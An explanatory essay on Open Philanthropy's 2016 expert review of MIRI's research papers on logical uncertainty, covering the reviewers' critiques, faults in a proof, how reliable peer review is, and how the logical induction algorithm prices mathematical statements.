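- If the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, its final probability may not correspond to any useful notion of uncertainty.
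- There was no obvious way to include prior beliefs.

Soares responded to the complaint about speed, which the second reviewer shared. He explained that MIRI had started from ideal theories of learning that no computer can run, and was not looking for practical algorithms. In that context, he wrote, "doubly exponential" mainly means "computable", which is progress. He did not respond directly to the first reviewer's point about early decisions.

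The second reviewer was "not extremely impressed" and wanted natural examples in which the new algorithm gives sensible probabilities and older ones do not. Soares conceded that the lack of examples was a weakness and gave an example. Ordinary arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, and some earlier methods treat them as independent. Those methods therefore assign zero probability to all of the axioms being true, so a program that uses them can't reason about arithmetic.

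This reviewer also thought the paper was trying to assign a probability of about 1/10 to the statement that a distant digit of pi is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues actually use that example in their conclusion to show what inductive coherence does not guarantee. The companion paper dealt with such patterns.

The first reviewer judged MIRI in general more harshly, saying, "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities", but warned that this judgment came from a careless look at the other papers. Soares replied that MIRI deliberately chose questions that did not fit established subfields, hoping that some deep problems were not very hard, only ill-suited to standard methods.

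### Learning from answers that arrive late

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) addresses the other half of the problem, predicting the results of large computations from those of smaller ones. It treats this as online learning, in which a program makes a prediction, later sees the right answer, and adjusts. A standard method is to keep a pool of forecasters and give the most weight to those with the best records. But larger computations take longer, so the answers arrive later and later, with no upper limit on the delay.

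They give an example in which this defeats the standard method. Suppose the outcomes come in ever longer batches, a single toss of a fair coin decides every outcome in a batch, and nobody sees the outcomes until the batch is over. After a batch of a million heads, a forecaster that always predicts heads has been right a million times in a row, though it has guessed only one toss correctly. The best forecaster gives heads a probability of one half every time.

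Their algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on predictions spaced far enough apart that the answer to each arrives before the next prediction is made, so each outcome counts once. They proved that if the pool contains a forecaster that makes the best possible predictions on some part of the sequence, EvOp eventually predicts that part equally well. They put almost no limit on how long this could take, and wrote that calling their bounds weak "is an understatement".

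This paper got the worst reviews of the three. The first external reviewer agreed that the results were new, but called the negative result trivial and the assumptions very strong. The reviewer found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to allow unlimited computing power in a theory of how to reason without enough of it. The reviewer also asked why the authors had not used the simplest existing algorithm, the exponentially weighted average, which weights forecasters by their past success. Soares answered that the coin example was designed to show that this algorithm fails, because by the end of a batch of heads it would give heads a probability close to 1.

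The reviewer's points about earlier research were better supported. The authors had misdescribed one paper on delayed answers and missed another, Quanrud and Khashabi's *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays*, which the revised version cites. That paper shows that, for standard algorithms, regret (the gap between a learner's total losses and those of the best fixed choice in hindsight) grows no faster than √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. This guarantees that the average regret over T predictions vanishes if D grows more slowly than T². In the coin example, the delays in a batch of length L add up to about L²/2, and the latest batch makes up most of T, so D grows about as fast as T² and the guarantee doesn't apply. The authors should have known about this result and explained why it did not solve MIRI's problem.

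The second external reviewer wrote that the paper added very little to what was known, because its setting was too general to analyse in theory or use in practice, and complained of "hand-waving" in the arguments. Soares agreed with almost all of this review. He thought neither of MIRI's two papers on logical uncertainty was especially compelling on its own, but he found it interesting that the simplest ways of solving the two halves of the problem turned out to be incompatible. Attempts to combine their advantages then led to logical induction.

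### The faults in the proof of Lemma 7

The first reviewer also found that the proof of the main theorem did not hold up as written. The trouble lay mostly in Lemma 7, which states that a forecaster making the best possible predictions never builds up an unlimited bad score. The proof adds up a series of random amounts, each of which should average zero given what the forecaster had seen when it made its prediction. It then shows that the total is unlikely to climb far. The reviewer had three main objections:

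- The authors defined the information available at each step in a way that depended on how many comparisons there would be in the end, which depends on later outcomes. Someone with that information might learn something about the future, and the amounts might then not average zero.
- They took an inequality that holds for any number fixed in advance and applied it to one that was itself random. The reviewer showed the danger with an extreme case. If the threshold is defined as whatever the total turns out to be, the total is certain to reach it, however unlikely the inequality makes that seem.
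- They asserted without proof that the steps form a Markov chain, in which the past affects the next step only through the current one.

The reviewer concluded that the proof as it stood did not establish the result, but suspected that considerable effort would fix it. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, a co-author, wrote a short technical note to clarify the proof, and MIRI updated the paper.

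The lemma is Lemma 1 in the revised version of *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. A footnote defines the information at each step as the time of the comparison and everything seen before it. That time can be computed from earlier observations, so it adds no information about the future. The proof also bounds the probability for each fixed number of comparisons and then sums the bounds, much as the reviewer suggested.

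A funder without mathematical training could not have found these faults, so they were a good reason to pay for an expert reading. But a brief note was enough to fix them, which makes them better evidence about how carefully the authors wrote than about whether the theorem was true.

### Whether the results would make AI safer

In the four public reviews, no adviser rated the paper under review as more promising than usual for safety research. One adviser called the work on reflection "fairly typical", and the other ratings were lower.

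The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* objected that its guarantees concern what a program will do eventually, while a real system runs for a limited time and then acts. A program that meets the standard can treat an unproved, false claim as certain, as long as more computing time would correct the mistake. A program altered to give arbitrary answers for its first trillion stages would still be inductively coherent, because changing a finite number of stages does not change a limit.

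The same adviser argued that a reasoner need not be strong to be safe, since a system that misses a pattern could be perfectly safe if it is suitably unsure of its answers. The adviser preferred work such as double Q-learning. Q-learning, a popular way of training systems by reward, tends to overestimate how good a situation is, and double Q-learning corrects this. Soares agreed that such work was valuable, but expected mainstream researchers to do it without MIRI's help. He described MIRI's papers as simple mathematical models meant to fill the most basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning. The adviser thought it "very possible" that they had misunderstood and misjudged the result.

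The adviser on *Asymptotic Convergence* had more sympathy for the topic. Systems that people understand better in theory are probably safer, which the adviser considered a fairly good reason to study logical uncertainty. But the paper in effect assumed that a forecaster that does well on short computations will also do well on long ones, so it did not address the main difficulty. The adviser also expected designers to get their models wrong in some way whatever they did, and preferred building systems that could tolerate the mistakes.

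Soares conceded much of this. He agreed with one adviser that people would most likely be unable to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build. He traced the disagreement to two other beliefs. Compared with the advisers, he thought it would be much harder to align a system smarter than people without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and easier for basic research to change what kind of advanced AI comes first. *MIRI update and fundraising case* also gives the first belief as a source of the dispute. Reading three papers more closely could not settle either question.

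After the meeting, Open Philanthropy reported that its advisers generally did not think solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. Some thought solutions could help but would be hard to reach. The advisers' strong consensus was that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its own low estimate of the agenda's relevance particularly tentative, and noted that some advisers saw significant potential value in versions of the agenda.

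### The graduate-student comparison

In Open Philanthropy's summary, both sets of reviewers found the technical progress "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The paper on reflection was a notable exception, and Kosoy's draft received very mixed reviews.

Open Philanthropy also asked the advisers how productive the authors had been overall. In its summary, the advisers judged the reviewed work to be about what one might expect from an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student in one to three years. They stressed "unsupervised" because they thought a student with a supervisor would have produced substantially more in that time.

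The comparison roughly measures how much competent technical work the papers contained, but not their relevance. The remark about supervision fits the reviews of *Asymptotic Convergence*, since a supervisor who knew online learning would probably have caught the missing references, the unfamiliar notation and the gaps in the proof.

The comparison with a student does not measure value for money either. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, far more than a student costs, but the five results were a selection of its research, weighted towards work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. The figure of one to three years summarised a conversation and was not calculated.

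The comparison also doesn't account for the choice of problem. A student in an established field can start from known methods and questions that others have shown to be manageable. MIRI's researchers were still trying to work out what a good answer would look like, and a year of that work may produce few results for a reviewer to count, whether or not the year was well spent. It is also unclear how much weight the advisers gave to logical induction. MIRI considered this result more impressive than its older work, but Open Philanthropy expected to remain substantially uncertain about it until a written version was available to review.

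## How far such expert reviews can be trusted

Open Philanthropy asked its external reviewers how hard it would be for someone else to get results like MIRI's. In the published reviews, the two reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* gave very different answers. The second thought any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. The first, who found the faults in Lemma 7, thought an expert such as a postdoc or junior professor would need a couple of weeks, and that a formally correct write-up would take a month or two.

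Part of the gap arose because the reviewers understood the main result differently. The second thought it was an algorithm that finishes in finite time, which is easy to arrange. The first thought it was a proof of convergence, which must cover infinitely many forecasters and random outcomes.

The two reviewers also disagreed about the facts. The second knew of no other paper on unbounded delays, while the first listed nine papers and theses on delayed answers and pointed out that results in two of them already allowed the delays to grow without limit. The first thought it trivially true that no algorithm can always keep up with the best forecaster, but the second doubted that MIRI's argument for discarding the usual measure of performance was correct. Both reviews were unfavourable, but because their reasons were incompatible, they support each other less than if they had found the same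 fault.

The adviser's notes on the paper show how easily a result can look trivial at first. After reading the abstract, the adviser thought of a very simple method, waiting for each answer before learning from the next, and hoped that MIRI had not spent 16 pages on it. After reading further, the adviser saw that this method would fail because it could wait forever for an answer that never arrived. The adviser still rated the difficulty as not very high.

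The reviewer of the paper on reflection estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, but thought the authors had probably finished it in less than a year of combined work. The skills were rare partly because universities trained students in more fashionable topics, so the estimate reflects how few people enter the field as well as how hard the work is.

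None of the published reviews gave an estimate for *Inductive Coherence*. One external reviewer left that question and four other questions on the form blank, and the other reviewer could not judge. Both advisers who reviewed the reflection paper said they were not well qualified to assess its technical quality, so Open Philanthropy had only one expert opinion on its quality. In 2017 Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had found the technical quality of MIRI's research difficult to evaluate.

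### What Soares predicted

Before the reviews came in, Soares sent Beckstead his estimates of how likely external reviewers were to find each paper "good", "meh" or "bad". He warned that he hadn't thought hard about the estimates.

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | External reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither reviewer was impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Both were critical |
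| *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | The only reviewer praised it |

Soares expected most readers of *Inductive Coherence* to say that the mathematics was correct but perhaps not hard, and that they didn't quite see what problem it solved. He expected readers of *Asymptotic Convergence* to complain that MIRI had ignored standard simplifications. Both predictions were close, and when MIRI (2016) announced the grant, Soares wrote that the reviews mostly matched his predictions.

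The probabilities themselves did less well. Nobody sorted the reviews into his three classes, so any score depends on a reader's judgement. Suppose that both reviews of *Inductive Coherence* count as "meh", both reviews of *Asymptotic Convergence* as "bad", and the review of the paper on reflection as "good". Multiplying the probabilities he gave to these outcomes gives:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0044

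Someone who gave each class a probability of one third would have scored 0.0041, almost the same as Soares. If the harsher review of *Inductive Coherence* counts as "bad", his score falls to 0.0015. Five reviews are too few to show much about his judgement, and the paper on reflection lowered his score the most. He had expected most reviewers not to understand that paper, partly because he remembered it as leaving out the motivation from AI, and he had expected a few to dismiss it as an attempt to get around Gödel's theorem. The actual reviewer easily understood its purpose.

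Soares also wrote that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. The first reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* then reported that the proof did not establish the main result, although MIRI fixed the proof with a short note.

Soares's low expectations were unusual for an author. Among researchers surveyed after submitting papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, the median author predicted about a 70% chance of acceptance, when the real rate was about 26% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Soares did not overrate his papers' chances in this way, but predicting poor reviews also gives a grantee a ready explanation when they arrive.

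### How much an unimpressed reviewer should count

MIRI had told the funder that, without time for much more discussion, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. A funder who believed this should have treated unfavorable reviews made without that discussion as only weak evidence that MIRI had made little progress.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a reviewer would call the work good 20% of the time if MIRI had made progress and 5% of the time if it had not. The chance of an unimpressed review is then 80% with progress and 95% without:

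likelihood ratio = 0.80 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.84

A bad review would lower a funder's estimate from 50% to about 46%. A good review would have a likelihood ratio of 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4 and would raise the estimate from 50% to 80%. So if MIRI was right, Open Philanthropy had commissioned a test that could help MIRI a lot but hurt it only slightly.

Several unfavorable reviews would lower the estimate more than one would. If the four external reviews of MIRI's two papers on logical uncertainty were independent, they would together lower it from 50% to about 33%. They were not fully independent, because two reviewers of the same badly explained paper will both be put off by the explanation, so the right figure is somewhere between 33% and 46%.

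By the same reasoning, the praise for the paper on reflection should have counted for more than those four reviews combined, because a ratio of 4 outweighs four ratios of 0.84. If MIRI asked a funder to discount the bad reviews, it had to give the good one this much weight to be consistent. However, the good review was evidence of progress on reflection and only weak evidence about logical uncertainty, where MIRI was doing most of the work under review.

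These results depend heavily on the assumed 20% chance that a reviewer would recognise real progress. If the chance were 60%, one unimpressed review would cut the 50% to about 30%. The paper on reflection is some evidence for a higher figure, since an outside specialist saw its merits without a long conversation. Daniel Dewey's experience is also some evidence, since he had the long conversations that MIRI said were necessary and still had serious doubts about the research. But Soares suggested in MIRI's announcement that MIRI's writing might be weak, or that the importance of the results might be hard to see from the papers alone. Either would make favourable reviews rarer even if the research was going well.

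### Whether useful ideas look easy

Yudkowsky had a more general reason to expect that good work would not impress reviewers. In an email that Soares reprints, he describes progress in AI safety as mainly progress in conceptual clarity. In his example, people first joke that it might be dangerous to hold the off switch of a powerful AI. Then someone realises that making an AI indifferent to its off switch is an open problem. Later someone solves it for an idealised machine with unlimited computing power, and much later someone finds a method that works on real systems. Yudkowsky thought much of the benefit would come from the early steps, because future researchers who know about a problem can avoid it. But these steps need no complex mathematics, so he expected them not to impress reviewers.

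He therefore read difficulty as a bad sign. He wrote that if MIRI's current solution to a problem looks hard, its researchers are still "flailing around" in a subject that confuses them. A useful technique would look obvious to any reviewer who hadn't spent five years on the problem. His example was Judea Pearl's work on causal models, where the central idea is simple although the theorems about it are complicated.

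Soares was probably right that reviewers undervalue the effort of finding a problem. Open Philanthropy had reviewers estimate how quickly someone could make comparable progress "if working on these questions", which leaves out the time spent finding the questions. Soares later said that MIRI had finished the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* in less than a week, which is within the range of the reviewers' estimates. He thought the impressive part was Scott Garrabrant's discovery that two natural ways of describing good reasoning about mathematics conflict. Neither reviewer estimated how long that discovery would take.

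But most ideas that look simple may be useless, even if useful ideas tend to look simple. Suppose 10% of ideas are useful, and that 90% of useful ideas look simple, as do 60% of useless ones. Learning that an idea looks simple would then raise the chance that it is useful from 10% to only about 14%. Yudkowsky also chose Pearl's work as an example because it succeeded, and people rarely remember the many simple ideas that went nowhere. Causal models earned their reputation because researchers found uses for them, but a funder judging a new idea has no such record.

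The argument is also hard to reconcile with MIRI's best review. Of the three papers, the one on reflection required the rarest skills, and by Yudkowsky's reasoning its difficulty would suggest that MIRI was still confused about reflection. A funder who accepted the argument could not treat the reviewer's respect for the technical work as a reason for confidence.

If easy results might be deep and hard results might show confusion, a reviewer's opinion of difficulty can't count against the research. Other things still could:

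- **An informed rejection.** Soares wrote that he would be very surprised if an adviser understood exactly why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, understood *Inductive Coherence*, and still thought that it had no bearing on the problem. The adviser who reviewed the paper admitted to a possible misunderstanding, so the review did not meet this condition.
- **Continued failure to solve the problems.** Soares expected it to become easier to judge MIRI's mathematical intuitions as it built up a record of solving its problems or failing to. For this to work as a test, MIRI would have to say in advance what would count as a solution and roughly when to expect one.
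- **Failure to make problems clear to others.** Yudkowsky thought the main benefit came from stating problems so crisply that people can see they are open. If capable researchers read MIRI's account of a problem and still couldn't see one, that would count against the work by his own standard.

Open Philanthropy also wrote that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later unless it saw a stronger case that the research was valuable.

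### The dispute over which papers to review

The reviewers could judge only the papers they received, and MIRI and its critics disagreed about whether these were the right ones. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff because it wanted to know whether MIRI's next hire would be likely to make valuable contributions. This was a sensible question for a funder considering a grant of $1.5 million a year, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. But reviews of papers chosen for this purpose may understate what MIRI's most experienced people could do, and Open Philanthropy also used the reviews to judge progress on the whole agenda.

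MIRI had also put forward "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", which Open Philanthropy did not send to reviewers. The problem comes from game theory. Players who learn to predict one another need to start by giving some probability to what the others will actually do, and it is hard to find a large class of strategies for which this is possible. Soares thought the paper would impress external reviewers more than the papers on reflection or optimal predictors, and gave it at least a 40% chance of a "good" from them. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* describes it as resolving a longstanding open problem, though one of its authors was an associate of that institute. More independent support came from the conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, which accepted the paper in 2016.

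A conflict of interest may explain the omission. Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid assessing collaborations with its adviser Paul Christiano, and the result uses reflective oracles, the subject of a 2015 paper he wrote with two MIRI researchers. If that was the reason, the precaution excluded one of MIRI's stronger papers from the review.

Gregory Lewis, who had criticised MIRI's lack of tangible accomplishments years earlier, discussed the question with Soares after the grant. Lewis thought it unfair to compare a selection of papers to one to three years of a student's work. But he was surprised that MIRI had not sent its best papers by academic standards, since people worried mainly about the technical quality of its research. He also doubted that reviewers had simply failed to understand, because Christiano and Dewey had both worked with MIRI and he could hardly imagine a more sympathetic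 hearing.

Soares replied that MIRI had few papers to choose from, having published only ten directly related to its research agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. MIRI had sent the results it considered most important. If he had been trying to impress reviewers, he might have picked the paper on the grain of truth and another by Andrew Critch on cooperation between programs. He attributed much of the trouble to miscommunication. He had meant to warn Open Philanthropy that the papers were weak evidence about MIRI's output, but thought its staff had understood the warning to cover only the external reviews. Dewey's summary of MIRI's views, written partway through the investigation, also contained many misunderstandings that Soares blamed on his own explanations.

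Soares's account weakens the case against MIRI's technical ability but does little to show that the research is relevant. A paper on game theory could have shown that MIRI's researchers were able to solve a recognised problem, but the advisers would still have had to decide whether the solution would make AI safer. Lewis also had a point about communication. If someone as well prepared as Dewey misunderstood the agenda for so long, other funders and researchers were unlikely to do better. Lewis lost a $1,000 bet, made at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI's research would not be more favourable.

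How Open Philanthropy divided up the work was also a problem. Soares considered *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* a single result, but Open Philanthropy counted them as two, and its external reviewers assessed each paper separately. The adviser on *Inductive Coherence* learned from a MIRI blog post that the two methods conflict, and thought the conflict might be more interesting than the paper.

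### The 2015 grants panel

An earlier group of experts had judged MIRI more favorably. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, ran a competition, funded mainly by Elon Musk, for research on keeping AI beneficial. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), nearly 300 applicants entered and 37 projects received money, including one led by Benya Fallenstein at MIRI. That award was $250,000 over three years, for workshops and a few person-years of research on the problems in MIRI's technical agenda, according to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015). Ramana Kumar won another $36,750 to study self-reference in higher-order logic (HOL) with Fallenstein.

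The panel was therefore willing to fund much the same agenda that reviewers found unimpressive a year later, but it was choosing between proposals. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) says that applicants submitted a summary of up to 500 words and then, if invited, a plan of up to 15 pages. Outside experts reviewed the plans and a panel of scientists ranked them. The criteria included rigour, originality and the team's qualifications, and they allowed for projects that would probably fail but would matter a great deal if they succeeded. The institute also gave priority to research that would still be useful if AI greatly surpassed its current abilities, which suited MIRI. A proposal can do well on all of these criteria before the applicants have proved anything.

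The MIRI grant was also much smaller, at about $83,000 a year compared with the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy considered in 2016. A funder can reasonably give a team a small grant and then decline to give it a large one after seeing its papers. One adviser in 2016 rated the paper about reflection roughly as promising as the proposals they had seen from this competition, so the two verdicts may differ less than they seem to.

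The panel was also not fully independent of the later review. Dario Amodei sat on the panel while advising Open Philanthropy, which contributed $1,186,000 to the competition, and Dewey helped to run the competition. In a later assessment, Open Philanthropy reported that Amodei had argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believed that none of the ten would have advanced without him, though it was not certain. If that is right, about a tenth of the winning projects reached the second round only because one panellist argued for them.

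### How often reviewers agree in other fields

Experiments in which separate groups judge the same work show how much a verdict depends on who the reviewers are. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two independent committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. About half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes this level of agreement as better than chance, but not by a very large margin. Two committees choosing at random would have agreed on about 23.5% of the papers they accepted.

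Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, with two committees reviewing each of 882 papers. Each committee normally had at least three reviewers and a more senior researcher who recommended a decision, and no member knew that another committee was reading the same paper. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%, whereas random decisions would have produced disagreement on about 35%. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite conclusions.

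The committees had particular trouble agreeing on the best work. One picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. On average, a committee accepted about 23% of the papers. That share rose to 49% among papers the other committee accepted, and fell only to 15% among those it rejected. So a rejection by one committee changed the chance of acceptance by the other less than an acceptance did, as in the worked example about MIRI, though the difference was much smaller here.

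*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* finds a similar pattern in grant applications. When a fixed score was the cut-off for funding, pairs of reviewers reached the same decision on 81–82% of the weaker applications but on only 33–35% of the strongest. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. Part of the difference comes from the cut-off, because two reviewers who rate a weak application "fair" and "deficient" both reject it, while two who rate a strong one "excellent" and "good" disagree about whether to fund it. But a funder who has to make a yes-or-no decision faces the same difficulty.

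The largest recent study is *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), which covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024. One of its measures of agreement was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. The averages for the four funders ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, below the 0.75 that researchers usually call good. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members, though Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to agree more. Only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement came from stable habits of particular reviewers, such as harshness, so replacing harsh reviewers would do little to help.

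Expert reviewers can agree closely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among the experts, usually three to a proposal, who assessed applications to an EU research programme. But agreement does not guarantee accuracy, since reviewers can share a mistake. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, a trial of ways to train reviewers, cites an earlier evidence review that calls peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance".

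A standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k reviewers' scores, where r is the reliability of a single reviewer:

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Earlier studies that Hesselberg and colleagues cite put the reliability of a single grant reviewer's ratings (r) between 0.17 and 0.37. At those values, two reviewers have a combined reliability of about 0.29 to 0.54, and reaching 0.75 takes 6 to 15 reviewers. These figures come from ordinary grant applications, which reviewers compare with many others of the same kind. Most of MIRI's external reviewers had no similar set of papers to compare MIRI's with, so their ratings may have been even less reliable.

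The formula applies to ratings, not to every part of a review. When the first reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* identified a faulty step in a proof, MIRI could check it without a second opinion. The other external reviewer complained of loose arguments but didn't mention that step, and the adviser called the technical quality reasonable. Adding reviewers makes finding such errors more likely, even if their ratings disagree, because only one of them has to notice. Open Philanthropy could therefore trust the specific faults its reviewers found more than their opinions of how impressive the work was.

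More reviewers would also have made those opinions more reliable, but very few were available. Open Philanthropy had found one reviewer for the paper on reflection, who considered roughly 20 people in the world qualified to do such work. A panel of 6 to 15 reviewers would have required between a third and three-quarters of them.

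## Judging by a major result: logical induction

In September 2016 MIRI published *Logical Induction*, a result that most of Open Philanthropy's reviewers had not seen. The paper describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and shows that this method has many of the properties researchers had wanted. A year later Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI to $1.25 million a year, largely because one machine learning researcher had reviewed this work very favourably.

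### Probabilities as prices

The method treats a probability as a price in an imagined market that sells shares in every mathematical statement. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%. The market sets new prices each day. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly works through ordinary proofs and adds each statement it proves to a list.

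Traders buy and sell at the listed prices. A trader here is a program that produces a set of trades for each day and can base them on the prices so far. It must run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

Traders can exploit bad prices. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem prover proves the statement, each new share costs 50 cents and is worth $1. The trader's gains grow without limit, although it risked only what it spent before the proof.

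A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose it pays $5 for ten shares in one statement at 20 cents each and ten shares in another at 30 cents each. If the theorem prover then shows that at least one of the two statements is true, the shares are together worth at least $10.

To make this precise, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every "world" that is still possible. A world W labels each statement true or false. It is still possible on day n if it agrees with everything proved so far and with the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". If Tᵢ stands for the trades on day i, including the money paid or received, the trader's net worth on day n in world W is:

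W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)

Take these values for every day n and every world still possible on that day. The trader exploits the market if the values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. In other words, the trader can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. The logical induction criterion is then:

no polynomial-time trader exploits the market

Any market that meets this criterion is a logical inductor. The criterion relaxes the standard set by an older argument for the laws of probability. If someone's probabilities break those laws, a bookmaker can sell them a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that loses them money whatever happens. But only someone who knew every logical fact would be safe from all such bets. Limiting the bookmaker to polynomial time gives a standard that a computer program can meet.

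### How the algorithm sets prices

There are infinitely many traders, and the algorithm has to guard against all of them. It does this by merging them into one combined trader and finding prices that the combined trader can't beat:

1. **List the traders.** The algorithm pairs every possible program with every polynomial time limit and stops any program that overruns. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on the resulting list. Only the first n traders take part on day n.
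2. **Give them budgets.** For each whole number b, the algorithm makes a copy of the trader that shrinks its trades whenever it might otherwise lose more than b dollars.
3. **Combine the copies.** The copy of the kth trader with budget b gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), so later traders and bigger budgets count for less. Adding up b × 2^(−k−b) over every k and b gives 2, so the combined trader can never lose more than $2.
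4. **Set the prices.** On day n, the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true.

The combined trader's total gains can therefore never exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. Suppose some trader on the list could exploit these prices. The combined trader contains a scaled-down copy of it, whose gains would grow without limit, while all the other copies together could lose at most $2. The combined trader would then also gain without limit, which contradicts the limit of $1.

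The fourth step is the difficult one, because the prices depend on the trades and the trades depend on the prices. An example is the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". At 40 cents the statement is true and traders should buy it, but at 60 cents it is false and they should sell. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance the market. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change gradually as prices change.

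One way to adjust the prices is to raise the price of everything the combined trader buys and lower the price of everything it sells, keeping each price between $0 and $1. Because the trader's orders change gradually as prices change, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain. The algorithm gets close enough to such a list by trying one set of fractions after another.

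### Why the price of a distant digit of pi approaches 10 cents

A trader has enough time by day n to compute the nth digit of pi, so Garrabrant and colleagues use digits much further out. Their nth statement is that the digit at position Ack(n, n) is a 7, where Ack is the Ackermann function. This function grows extremely fast. In its usual form, Ack(3, 3) is 61, and Ack(4, 4) has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

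Suppose that on day n a share in the nth statement always costs 7 cents. A trader could buy a share, wait until the theorem prover has worked out the digit, and then buy a share in that day's statement. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, 1,000 shares would cost $70 and pay about $100. The trader could repeat this forever with limited losses, because it never has more than one undecided share and the winning shares more than cover the cost of the losing ones. So a market with this price fails the criterion. If the price were 13 cents, a trader could make a similar profit by selling. Traders would have the same opportunity if the price kept straying from 10 cents by some fixed amount, so the price has to approach 10 cents.

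The argument works only if no polynomial-time method can pick out positions where 7s are more or less common than usual, even by studying the market's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues assume this about pi without proving it. If such a method existed, some trader would use it, and the prices would have to reflect the pattern. The price of each statement still eventually moves to $0 or $1 after the theorem prover has computed the digit.

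### What else follows from the criterion

Researchers had been proposing properties that a good reasoner about mathematics should have since at least 1950. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 of them, and their algorithm has the first 12. They designed it to have only two, being computable and being hard to exploit, and then proved that the other ten follow. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a short version of the work, also present the properties as consequences of this one criterion. Most of the proofs describe a trader who would get rich if the property failed:

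- **Convergence.** The price of every statement eventually settles. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- **Coherence in the limit.** The final prices obey the laws of probability. If a proved statement stayed at 95 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 5 cents each time.
- **Calibration.** Of the statements that cost about 80 cents when the market has to judge them, about 80% are true, provided that this percentage settles down at all.
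- **Learning patterns before proofs arrive.** Suppose a fast program lists theorems that get harder and harder to prove, so that the first takes a day, the second ten days and the third 100 days. The price of the nth theorem on day n must still approach $1. Otherwise a trader could buy the cheap ones and wait for the proofs.
- **Open-mindedness.** If the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, its final price is above zero and below $1. If the price sank to zero, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 but would own more and more shares that might still pay out.
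- **Self-trust.** Today's price for a statement approaches what the market itself predicts the price will be on a given later day. The market can even price statements about its own prices without falling into paradox.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare pattern learning to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas without rigorous proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before anyone had proved it.

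One external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* complained that it wasn't clear why its properties were the right ones to ask for. *Logical Induction* has a better answer, because its other properties follow from the idea that a good reasoner should be hard to exploit. A reader who accepts that idea doesn't have to accept each property separately.

### How the result joined two weaker papers

Logical induction combines the strengths of the methods in *Inductive Coherence*, which respected logical relationships between statements, and *Asymptotic Convergence*, which learned from observed frequencies. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. An inductively coherent method will eventually make the probabilities of the three outputs add up to about 1, but it could give 98% to one of them for no reason. A logical inductor will also make each probability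 match how often that output occurs, unless a better way to predict it is available.

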